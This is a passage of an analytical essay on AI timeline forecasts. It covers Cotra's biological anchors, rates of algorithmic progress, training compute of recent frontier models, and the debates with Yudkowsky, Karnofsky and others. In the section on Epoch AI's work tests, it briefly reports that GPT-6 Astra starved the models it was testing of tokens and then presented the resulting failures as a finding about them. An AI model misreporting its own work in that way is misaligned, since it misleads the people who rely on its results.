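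That can't be the whole explanation, because later estimates of progress in image recognition were higher too. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a 2022 estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that computer vision methods improve by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which halves the computation required every nine months. Hernandez and Brown's estimate, based on six networks, was a slower halving every 16 months, and Cotra then lengthened that time by half or more.

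*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared over 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. The 90% interval for the halving time is two to 22 months. If physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year, a gap of eight orders of magnitude would close in 11 years at the slow end of that interval and in a little over three at the fast end. The threefold rate behind the revised forecasts is therefore much less certain than the growth of physical computation, which researchers can estimate from chips and training times.

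A single multiplier may also be the wrong way to describe better methods. An improvement may help large networks more than small ones, in which case tests on small networks give the wrong figure for the largest runs. Developers usually make smaller adjustments towards the end of training, and a saving that looks large before that stage can disappear by the end. Crox lists other possibilities, including that some gains don't carry over to the next generation of models and that better methods act more like an exponent on computation than a multiplier.

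A sudden change of pace would be especially hard to describe with a steady multiplier. Standard scaling laws suggest that a language model's loss falls more and more slowly, because each tenfold increase in effective compute removes a fixed fraction of a shrinking reducible loss. If the loss instead began to fall five times as fast as before, and the constants in those laws stayed the same, effective compute would have to grow by at least five times as many orders of magnitude a year, which means going from about one to five or more. Developers might instead have found methods or data that change the constants, and a forecaster couldn't capture such a change by raising the multiplier above threefold a year.

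Measurements based on loss also leave out improvements made after a model has learned to predict text. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, three of four measures of ability began rising faster around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers were using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer in the same months, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

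### If the supply slows down

The revised dates rely on growth rates from a period when budgets were rising rapidly. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concludes that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be possible by 2030, limited first by electric power and then by chip production. Cotra projected about 9 × 10^27 FLOP for 2030, some 20 times less. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* was more cautious still. Its median forecast for the largest training run of 2025 was 8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a fifth of what Grok 4 used.

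After that, companies would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on each new generation. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will then grow three to four times more slowly, so progress equal to that of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years. Training text would run short at about the same time.

Algorithmic progress might also slow down, because researchers need computation to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this link in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Because METR's time horizons and training compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they conclude that the two must grow in proportion. Their model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving its own methods ever faster without more computing power. Crox assumed a milder effect, with progress in methods slowing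 by half as much as growth in physical computation. In Davidson's model, by contrast, AI researchers could make up for slower growth in chips.

If Whitfill and colleagues are right and physical computation slows as much as *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts, growth in effective compute would fall from about elevenfold a year to roughly twofold. That is slightly slower than Cotra assumed in 2020. Her rates were much too low for the years up to 2026, but they could be about right for the 2030s if AI has not taken over AI research by then.

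## What do training runs up to 2026 show?

Cotra argued in her forecast that if a small amount of computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it by 2020. The largest known training run of 2026 used more than 9,000 times as much computation as AlphaStar's, so the same argument now excludes much larger amounts. Recent systems also allow a more direct test, because some of their abilities are hard to reconcile with the idea that those abilities require a network the size of a brain.

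### If it were cheap, somebody would have done it

Cotra applied this discount to all her hypotheses. The discount shrank steadily with each order of magnitude between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, so 10^25 FLOP kept about half its original probability. The short-horizon hypothesis lost about 10% of its probability, a third as much as the lifetime anchor, and the remaining hypotheses each lost less than 5%.

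At her 2020 prices, 10^27 FLOP would have cost $10 billion, and a company might refuse to spend that much even on a good idea. She also thought a very low compute requirement would imply an implausibly sudden jump, missed by investors, from AI adding hundreds of billions of dollars a year to adding hundreds of trillions.

In 2020 this was largely an inference from what companies had not tried. By June 2025, however, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* included over 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the lifetime anchor. Money is also less of an obstacle. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

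Updating the discount to 2026 would move its lower end to about 10^27 FLOP. Half of Cotra's distribution for the lifetime anchor, before any discount, lay below that. The upper end, where the discount disappears, would move less. The largest runs already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so $10 billion would pay for a run only 10 to 100 times larger, which should put the upper end between 10^28 and 10^29 FLOP.

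These thirty failures are weaker evidence than thirty independent failures would be, because most of the models come from one family of methods, in which a network learns to predict text and then receives further training. If that family can't produce transformative AI at 10^26 FLOP, repeated attempts add little evidence after the first. Byrnes's objection to Cotra, that companies can't run an algorithm nobody has discovered, is as strong in 2026 as it was in 2021.

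### The runs and the anchors

Developers rarely publish how much computation they used to train their leading models. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes how Epoch AI estimates the missing figures. If the size of the network and the amount of data are public, Epoch AI calculates the number of operations from them. Otherwise it uses the chips and training time, the cost, or the model's benchmark scores. It labels each estimate as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, with 90% confidence.

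| Training run or anchor | FLOP | Multiple of the lifetime anchor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 | Calculated from published size and data |
| Lifetime anchor | 10^24 | 1 | Carlsmith's central brain estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 3 × 10^24 | 3 | Calculated from published size and data, pretraining only |
| GPT-4 (2023) | over 10^25 | over 10 | Estimate |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 | under 100 | Developer's statement |
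| GPT-4.5 (2025) | over 10^26 | over 100 | Estimate, from about ten times GPT-4's pretraining |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 500 | Estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 9.4 × 10^26 | 940 | Estimate |
| Short-horizon median | 10^31 | 10^7 | Cotra, for 2020 methods |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 10^17 | Cotra |

Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated training compute. Epoch AI had long listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute estimate, so a larger run may already have taken place.

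These uncertainties matter little for a comparison with the anchors. If the GPT-6 Astra estimate belongs to the least certain class, the true figure could be anywhere from 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. The bottom of that range is 30 times the lifetime anchor, and the top is less than 1/300 of the short-horizon median. The uncertainties matter more for estimating how much computation a given ability takes, because an estimate that Epoch AI derived from a model's benchmark scores isn't independent evidence of how much computation those scores required.

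The row for Claude comes from a December 2026 statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He wrote that people tend to overestimate the computation used to train the company's models. He said most of those released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many far less, even though some of them advanced the state of the art. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes the training after pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" allows exceptions, and guessed that Fable, the strongest series, had used more, perhaps 3 × 10^26 FLOP for its first version.

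### How fast the finished models run

Training compute now far exceeds the lifetime anchor, but the compute used to run models is still mostly at or below estimates for the brain. A model that uses 10^12 parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. At 100 tokens a second, it uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is twice Moravec's figure for the brain and a fifth of Carlsmith's.

Few leading developers publish the size of their models, but the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its models' parameters. Its R1 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them per token, which takes about 7 × 10^10 FLOP. Generating 100 tokens a second therefore takes 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, slightly below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use 450 billion parameters per token, which would take 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s at the same speed.

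A hundred tokens a second is about 20 times as fast as people read. At a reader's pace of five tokens a second, the trillion-parameter model would use 10^13 FLOP/s and DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^11. Cotra's central figure for a transformative model was 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience at human speed, a thousand times what the trillion-parameter model would use. By her figures, a mouse's brain does about 10^12 FLOP/s, so the trillion-parameter model would use about as much computation as ten mouse brains, and DeepSeek-R1 less than half as much as one.

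All these figures are for one copy of a model answering one user. A data centre runs many copies at once, and they can work on the same problem.

### What the models can and can't do

Models have become good at long pieces of ordinary work, and the best often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also contributes to its own development, and the size of that contribution matters for Cotra's revised 2022 standard, under which a model that could automate most AI research would be enough. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this contribution at one company, but outsiders can't check its conclusions closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

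Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked whether Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, and answered "almost". This standard leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as he noted, most actual jobs. He also found that the model was far behind people on important parts of many tasks that the standard does cover.

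Epoch AI has looked for such gaps by giving models its staff's work and grading the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

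Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for those two newer models and four others. None of the six met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

AI agents fall further short on paid freelance work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes a real project, such as an architectural drawing or an animation, at least as well as the professional who was paid to do it. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index first came out.

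Both tests require complete work of professional quality, so a model can improve a great deal and still produce work that a person has to fix. Epoch AI has already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try. The results rule out the claim that present models can replace a remote worker in every task, as Cotra originally pictured a transformative system doing. They are much less useful for judging how far away such a system is, because a model that meets 65% of the criteria may have met the easy ones, and nobody knows how much more computation the rest would take.

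### Why one training figure is no longer enough

For several years, each main GPT model was roughly 100 times larger than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that if OpenAI had continued this pattern, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict text. GPT-5 actually used less compute than GPT-4.5.

Larger pretraining runs still improved models, but researchers had found ways to improve a model afterwards that took less computation. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used Meta's eight Llama 3 language models to test whether larger runs still helped. The models range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Meta released them within eight months, so its methods probably changed little between them. Extrapolating from their scores, tmychow found that GPT-4.5 did at least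 as well as expected from its extra computation.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* gives the same reason for OpenAI's choice. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up the later stages, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra fits that forecast.

Those later stages rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The 6*NT* rule doesn't fit this kind of training well, because the model has to generate its own training data. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If developers generate ten equally long attempts at a task and train on only the best, they use 26 FLOP per parameter for each token they keep, over four times as much as in pretraining. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that measurements of pretraining loss miss this work.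 Comparing one model's pretraining compute with another's total compute can therefore be misleading.

Training runs are also becoming harder to separate. Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic keep training existing networks instead of starting from scratch for every release, and that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the outputs of a larger model. If so, the computation used to train the larger model contributed to Opus 4.8 but isn't necessarily included in its total. A figure below 10^26 FLOP would then cover only the last step taken by a company that already had a stronger model, which is less than the computation needed to reach the same result from scratch.

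Epoch AI's figures also leave out experiments, because they cover only the final run. Epoch put OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. It estimated that GPT-4.5's final training run cost $400 million, which would be less than a tenth of that spending in either year.

The biggest complication is that a model that reasons in writing can use more computation on a hard problem after training, by writing more, checking its work and starting again. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A model with 10^12 parameters in use does the same amount of computation in writing 1.8 million tokens, and DeepSeek-R1 does it in writing about 49 million. A thousand copies of the larger model, each writing 100 tokens a second for a week, would use about 10^23 FLOP, as much as AlphaStar's entire training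 run.

Writing out even a very long answer takes little compute by comparison. At ten tokens a line, a program of a million lines is 10 million tokens long. The larger model would need about 2 × 10^19 FLOP to write it, or as much computation as a brain does in five and a half hours. Finding an answer worth writing out can take far more, since the model may try many approaches that fail.

Cotra's estimates assume a network that does a fixed amount of computation for each second of human-speed experience. A trillion-parameter model could match her 10^16 FLOP by writing 5,000 tokens for every second a person would spend on the task. Whether this helps as much as a larger network depends on the task. It probably helps most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each attempt, and least where success depends on judgement and there is no quick test. Developers can therefore train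 less if they use more computation each time they run the system, so the training requirement is better described as a trade-off.

### What the runs imply about the requirement

A training run that doesn't produce transformative AI shows that its computation wasn't enough with the methods and data its developers used. GPT-6 Astra used 940 lifetimes of computation without producing transformative AI, which refutes the claim that present methods learn about as efficiently as a person. That holds even at the top of Carlsmith's range, where a lifetime is 10^26 FLOP and GPT-6 Astra used about nine lifetimes. The run doesn't refute the claim that one lifetime would be enough for a learner as good as a child.

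More training computation also doesn't reliably mean a more capable system. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same average score on Epoch AI's work. But if Nesov's guess is roughly right, Anthropic trained the first Fable model with about a third of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-6 Astra. Differences in methods and data may therefore make up for a threefold difference in computation.

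A training run that produced transformative AI would be stronger evidence about the compute required than a run that failed to. If one succeeded with 10^27 FLOP, that amount would be enough, regardless of any estimate based on brains. Cotra's short-horizon median is 10,000 times higher, at 10^31 FLOP, but it assumes the methods of 2020. If methods have improved threefold a year since then, the equivalent for 2026 is about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, which is only 15 times GPT-6 Astra's total and well within the spread she allowed. At the slower rate of improvement she assumed, the equivalent is 2.5 × 10^30 FLOP, and a success at 10^27 would suggest that her short-horizon median was far too high. At either rate, such a success would be strong evidence against the medium and long horizons, whose medians would still be at least 40,000 times too high.

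Network size is a more direct test of whether a machine has to match the brain. Cotra assumed about 3 × 10^14 parameters. If a model with 10^12 parameters turned out to be transformative, her estimate would be about 300 times too high, regardless of improvements in training. In 2020 she considered a network with 10^12 parameters and thought it unlikely to be enough.

No such system exists yet, but the partial successes already point that way. In 2020 Cotra said that language models ought to be less capable than mice, and that this wasn't obviously wrong. That is very hard to say now that models using about as much compute to run as a few mouse brains can finish a day's programming. One reply is that programming is a narrow ability, like a calculator's arithmetic, and that human intelligence needs most of its compute for perception, movement or learning an unfamiliar job. The results from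 Epoch AI and the Remote Labor Index are consistent with this reply. But a system would have to program well to automate AI research, and each ability that turns out to need less compute leaves fewer abilities that could justify the larger figure.

For some time, no training run will be large enough to test the higher estimates by reaching them without producing transformative AI. If the compute used in the largest run grew fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra's total, it would reach 10^31 FLOP in about six years and the evolution anchor in 20.

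## Can biology tell us what AI will need?

Training runs can't yet test the higher estimates of the computation transformative AI will need, so anyone who relies on those estimates is assuming that a quantity taken from biology is a reasonable guide to what a machine will require. Yudkowsky rejects that assumption in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (December 2021). He thinks no correction to Moravec's figures or Cotra's would help. Most of the essay is a dialogue in which characters called Moravec and OpenPhil defend their forecasts. Yudkowsky invented their lines, so the essay is evidence of his views and not of theirs.

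### Hardware, knowledge and the link between them

Yudkowsky thinks it is fairly safe to predict that somebody will eventually build human-level AI, because brains show that it is possible and researchers keep making progress. Dating it is much harder. The date depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available, which forecasters can graph and extend
- how much people know about building minds, which grows but is very hard to measure
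- how much computing power it takes to build AI at each level of knowledge, about which he says we know almost nothing

If *S*(*t*) is the computing power available in year *t*, *K*(*t*) is the state of knowledge, and *R*(*K*) is the requirement at that state, then AI becomes possible in the first year when

*S*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*K*(*t*)).

Biology supplies one number, the amount of computation that nature used. Yudkowsky argues that this number doesn't lie on the curve *R*, because natural selection didn't start from any level of human knowledge.

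He illustrates the problem with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could work out the date of the disaster without knowing today's minimum. Guessing the minimum in five different ways, with wide error bars on each, wouldn't help. He thinks Cotra's set of hypotheses has the same problem.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) offers a similar parody. A Victorian scientist wants to know when people will travel through space. The Moon already does, so he extrapolates the growth in ship length until ships are as big as the Moon and, with some deliberate fudging, gets 2052, Cotra's median year. But a longer ship can't do what a rocket does, whereas computation can to some extent replace knowledge. Someone who knew nothing about Go strategy could in principle search every possible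 game, and someone who knew nothing about minds could try to rerun evolution. Both would take absurd amounts of computation, and algorithmic progress consists of finding ways to use less. Cotra's model includes all three of Yudkowsky's factors, so the dispute is over whether her values for the last two are at all informative.

### The brain's twenty watts

Yudkowsky argues that the brain's computation is as bad a basis as its energy use for predicting what human-level AI will need or when it will arrive. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody infers that human-level AI will use 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power, which they could already do in the 1940s. He says people reject this inference because they know how differently brains and computers use energy. Cells break down food and pump ions across membranes, while chips switch currents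 with transistors. People know far less about how brains and future machines use computation, and he expects the differences there to be just as large.

The argument shows that a forecaster needs some reason to expect brains and machines to need similar amounts of a resource. For computation, there is at least a weak reason. A program gives the same answers on an efficient chip as on a wasteful one, so its abilities depend on the operations it performs and only indirectly on the energy they take. Researchers can also compare brains and machines task by task, as Carlsmith did with image classifiers. But the ratio varies enormously between tasks. A calculator multiplies with far less computation than a brain uses, while some tasks are still beyond any machine, however much computation it uses. A forecaster who allows for that variation gets a very wide range around the brain's figure.

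Yudkowsky also denies that the brain's rate is a minimum. He is confident that a builder who knew enough could make a mind as capable as a person's with fewer FLOP/s than the brain uses. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can take at most about 100 sequential steps in half a second, while a chip can take a billion. A machine that performs 1,000 operations in sequence can imitate one that performs them in parallel, but the reverse often fails, so the brain may have to use parallel methods where a chip could use a sequential method that needs less computation. Precise components can also imitate noisy ones with less computation than noisy components need to imitate precise ones.

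He adds that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy for its computation as thermodynamics requires. Jacob Cannell disputed this kind of claim in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where he said the brain is roughly at the physical limits for practical computers. Neither view settles much, because a chip's energy efficiency doesn't determine how efficient its program is.

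### Errors in one direction

Researchers rarely forget methods, so the smallest amount of computation known to be enough for a task can fall but almost never rises. Yudkowsky concludes that an estimate based on the best current method will be too high for whatever method people eventually use. Widening the distribution around the same median doesn't correct the overestimate.

His example is the computation done by evolution. By his own account, in about 2006 he dismissed a forecast based on it because the figure was absurdly large. He didn't foresee that gradient descent would become the standard way to train neural networks. But he reasoned that the main attraction of simulating evolution was that it required no understanding of minds, and that people with decades to find a method that needed less computation would do so.

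Cotra allowed for better methods by halving the compute requirement every few years. Yudkowsky replied that developers would switch to a different approach, perhaps one for which her parameter counts had no meaning, rather than keep training the same brain-sized network with steadily less compute. His example was mixture-of-experts, which divides a network into parts and uses only some of them for each input, although he didn't expect it to lead anywhere. DeepSeek later built R1 this way, which supports his claim that methods needing less compute keep appearing. But a mixture of experts is still a neural network trained by gradient descent, and Cotra's allowance was meant to cover this sort of saving.

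Another objection to the one-sided argument is that in 1988 it would have implied that Moravec's figure for the brain was too high and that AI should therefore come sooner than he thought. Yudkowsky raises this objection himself and gives it some weight. His own early forecasts were too optimistic. He once had a T-shirt that read "Singularity 2005", and in 1999 he called 2020 the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to take off.

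A forecaster can overestimate the computation that a perfected method needs and still expect AI too soon, because nobody has found the method yet. Yudkowsky's considered view is that Moravec's number was almost irrelevant to the date, and that the right answer at the time was "I don't know". This resolves the contradiction in his argument, but it also means that a predictable error in the compute estimate doesn't lead to a predictable error in the date.

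For people who insist on using biology, Yudkowsky suggests a scale between two figures that he considers bad: the computation needed to rerun evolution and the computation of one brain. In 1960, rerunning evolution might have been the least demanding route anyone could name. By his count, gradient descent moved the requirement about ten orders of magnitude towards the brain, and later discoveries should move it further. Cotra's central estimate is six orders of magnitude below the evolution figure and eleven above the brain figure. The scale doesn't show how quickly the requirement will fall. Yudkowsky also thinks progress could continue past the brain figure. He imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995, which had roughly a millionth of the speed that Moravec estimated for the brain in 1998.

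### Old methods on bigger computers

If methods double in efficiency every two or three years, an old method with enough extra computation should match a new one. Yudkowsky calculated that, on this assumption, techniques from before 2017 should have been able to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with only about twice its computation. Techniques from 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computation DeepMind's AlphaGo used.

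He found both implausible, because researchers in 2006 had few ways to turn more computation into better results. Networks with more than a few layers didn't train properly, and making them wider didn't help much. The winning 2007 entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings, averaged the outputs of 107 models. A modern researcher would expect the team to train one large model instead, but nobody then had a standard way to make that work.

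In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Christiano supplied measurements comparing Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a much later program without a neural network. With modern software, a team could have won that championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, and modern hardware would have let a team win at far less than a thousandth of the cost. By this measure, hardware had contributed several times more than software. Software contributed more to reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs basically can't reach it on any amount of hardware.

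A fiftyfold saving over about 20 years is a halving every three and a half years, the slowest rate in Cotra's model. No halving time describes the gain for the 2015 standard. Mark Xu, another commenter, explained the difference by supposing that additional computation helps each method within a certain range, past which the returns fall steeply. On his account, a new method is somewhat more efficient inside the old range and also extends it, so that progress can continue as hardware improves. Xu counted most of the benefit of extending the range as hardware progress. Charlie Steiner wasn't persuaded, and thought better software could still change the hardware needed for human-level AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and much less predictably than chips improve.

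Cotra's requirement resembles the 2015 case because it is the amount of computation that the methods of 2020 would need for a result nobody had obtained with them. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, asked what the number could mean if those methods stop improving long before they reach that result. The true amount might then be astronomical, even if AI built with other methods were close. Kokotajlo answered that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough, and pointed to the projects he had imagined for a computer a trillion times faster. Cotra's calculation is weakest here. It holds if Kokotajlo is about right, or if new methods arrive regularly enough to keep extending the range over which more computation helps. Otherwise, both the starting figure and the rate at which it falls are meaningless.

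### Hardware as the input that changes most

In the most popular comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Shulman defended forecasts that start from hardware. Progress in AI comes from computation, researchers' work and time. He observed that computation had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the labour applied to AI had grown by only a few. More hardware also helps researchers directly, because they can run more experiments and use methods that work only at a large scale. He thought forecasters should consider all three inputs but focus most on the one that changes most.

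Kosoy objected that knowledge accumulates even if the number of researchers stays the same, so slow growth in labour doesn't mean slow growth in knowledge. Shulman replied that researchers had other evidence, such as trials of old and new programs on old and new machines, and that it mostly pointed to hardware as the larger contributor. Christiano's chess results show how much that conclusion depends on the target.

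Shulman also thought that even rough hardware figures narrow the range of plausible requirements. The total computation done by evolution makes extremely high requirements unlikely, and a system with less computing power than an insect's brain is unlikely to be human-level AI. Spending was rising so quickly that, over the next decade or so, training runs would cover much of the distance between the largest existing runs and an amount of compute that ought to be more than enough. Someone with no idea where in that range the requirement lies should put a lot of probability on those years, and less on later years, when growth will have slowed. This reasoning works without an accurate estimate of the brain's computation, but it assumes that the requirement lies within the range, which Yudkowsky doubts.

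Shulman judged Moravec's record much less harshly than Yudkowsky did. Computers had become cheaper more slowly than Moravec expected, and AI was years behind his forecasts, but a boom in AI that relied heavily on computation had begun in about the right range of computing power. One boom is limited evidence, but it is a better result than the complete failure Yudkowsky described. In Yudkowsky's essay, Moravec expects human-level AI, not just a fast enough supercomputer, in about 2010. Christiano called this a likely misreading, and Kokotajlo looked through *Mind Children* and found no date for AI that early. Moravec's deadline for AI hadn't passed when Yudkowsky wrote, so his forecast wasn't yet an example of the method failing.

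Yudkowsky was also suspicious of Cotra's 2020 forecast of about 2050 because it matched a remark by the writer Charles Platt that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away. *Biological Anchors* recounts how Barnett checked this rule against a collection of past forecasts. A line fitted to all of them implied a wait of more than 30 years for a forecast made in 2020. When he left out predictions of dates after 2100, which he admitted was arbitrary, the median wait was 25 years. The rule is therefore only loosely true. It gives us reason to ask whether forecasters adjust their inputs until the answer sounds sensible, but it doesn't show which of Cotra's inputs, if any, were wrong.

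### Bounds on the date

Karnofsky published his case for treating Cotra's figures as bounds a few weeks before Yudkowsky's essay appeared. He thought useful but narrow systems would spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually become broader, until some combination of them could automate enough of science. He didn't expect anyone to build transformative AI in one enormous run of trial and error. He used Cotra's calculation to estimate the date by which it would be surprising if nothing had worked.

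| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability (2021) | Range he found defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33–90% |

Karnofsky set these probabilities by judgment rather than taking them directly from the model. He would normally translate "mildly surprised" as 60–65%, but he lowered the figure for 2060 to 50% because he thought such an unusual claim carried a burden of proof. Cotra projected that by 2100 somebody could afford as much computation as all animals in history had done. Researchers would also have had 80 years to solve other problems, which is longer than programmable computers had existed. For 2036, Karnofsky could describe plausible routes to transformative AI, but each depended on several uncertain assumptions, such as short training tasks being enough.

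Karnofsky's upper limit on the probability for 2036 has held up worst. Forecasters who now expect human-level AI in about 2030 put the probability by that date far above 50%, a view he said he would have had trouble sympathising with. An upper bound on the computation needed can't justify such a limit, as Karnofsky acknowledged in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). His case against very early dates rested mostly on the lack of strong arguments for them, and he wrote that people with other reasons to expect AI soon needn't change their minds because of Cotra's work.

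### Upper bounds, lower bounds or neither

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the biological figures give an upper bound, though neither treated them as a lower bound. Karnofsky argued that by the time somebody can afford the brute-force method, somebody will have used either that method or a cheaper one. Yudkowsky replied that this assumes the brute-force method works, an assumption he called "not only tentative but probably false". He suspected that a network of GPT's exact design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to the GPT design, with decades of further innovation, was a strong contender, and he called his own version of the assumption "tentative and probably true".

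Models have since gone well past GPT-4, which counts against Yudkowsky's guess but doesn't quite refute it, because developers also changed the designs and added new kinds of training. Karnofsky's version allowed for such changes, so it fits this progress more easily. Nobody has scaled a network to the size Cotra assumed, so the claim that such a network would be enough remains untested.

According to Kosoy, a biological figure would be an upper bound if researchers find the best available method soon after computers become fast enough to use it, and if natural selection couldn't discover methods beyond researchers' reach. Machines would then match brains at the same amount of computation if brains use the best method, and sooner if brains use a worse one.

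She then asked which biological figure this applied to. Computers had already passed Moravec's figure. The lifetime anchor was only about ten times the compute of the largest training runs of the day, so it implied that AI was very close, while evolution's total computation implied a long wait. The brain-sized networks, to which Cotra gave most of her weight, didn't fit the argument. Their compute estimates assumed that researchers would keep using present methods, but under Kosoy's supposition they would soon replace them.

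Training runs have since passed the lifetime anchor without producing a machine with an adult's full range of abilities, so some part of the condition must fail for that anchor. Researchers may be slow to find the right method even when computers are fast enough. Gwern read Moravec as allowing for this delay, since serious research can begin only once the hardware exists, and "seeds take time to sprout". Alternatively, the anchor may be too low because it leaves out what evolution contributed.

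Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagree about how soon new approaches will replace present ones. Yudkowsky expected that if human-level AI arrived in about 2040, it would use methods nobody could yet describe. Karnofsky thought this was too confident. Neural networks had produced most of the previous decade's breakthroughs, and he suspected that the field had changed direction more often before 2012 because it was making less progress. He also wouldn't bet on software well over a hundred times as efficient as the brain within the next few decades, although he accepted it might be possible in principle.

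Being unsure is also no reason to default to these figures, because greater uncertainty doesn't push a forecast towards 2050 or any other particular date. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who claims total ignorance and, because people have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AI, puts the median another 50,000 years away. That distribution is far more spread out than Cotra's, but it gives AI only about a 1% chance of arriving in the next thousand years, which almost anyone would consider wildly overconfident.

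### What Open Philanthropy believed

In December 2025 the argument resumed over how Open Philanthropy had used the estimate. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) asked readers to disprove his belief that a median of about 30 years had controlled the organisation's funding. If he was right, Open Philanthropy had used the Cotra report it paid for to pick a date, despite what Karnofsky wrote about bounds.

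Several people replied from memory to the LessWrong post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. One wrote that many of the staff had expected AI in under 30 years, and that most of the safety funding had gone to work aimed at early arrival or high risk. Another, who had helped build Davidson's model, with its earlier dates, recalled that the basic version existed by December 2021. Yudkowsky had also criticised a circle of researchers at Oxford, and the philosopher Toby Ord replied with the results of an exercise he ran there in 2017. Eight people's median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079 and centred on 2034. These replies show that people close to the organisation could know Cotra's work, or the same facts, and expect AI at quite different dates, but they don't show how far her median affected particular grants.

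Kokotajlo recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each input to what he thought was right, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people choose a date by intuition and then look for inputs that give it. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. A model that gives 2030 or 2050 depending on its user's judgement can show which judgements matter, but it can't provide independent support for either date.

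Barnett disagreed that events had refuted Cotra. She had forecast a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, and he still considered a median of about 2050 reasonable for growth that fast, though his own median was 2045. Critics who say her date is too late are usually thinking of human-level AI, which might come years before such growth.

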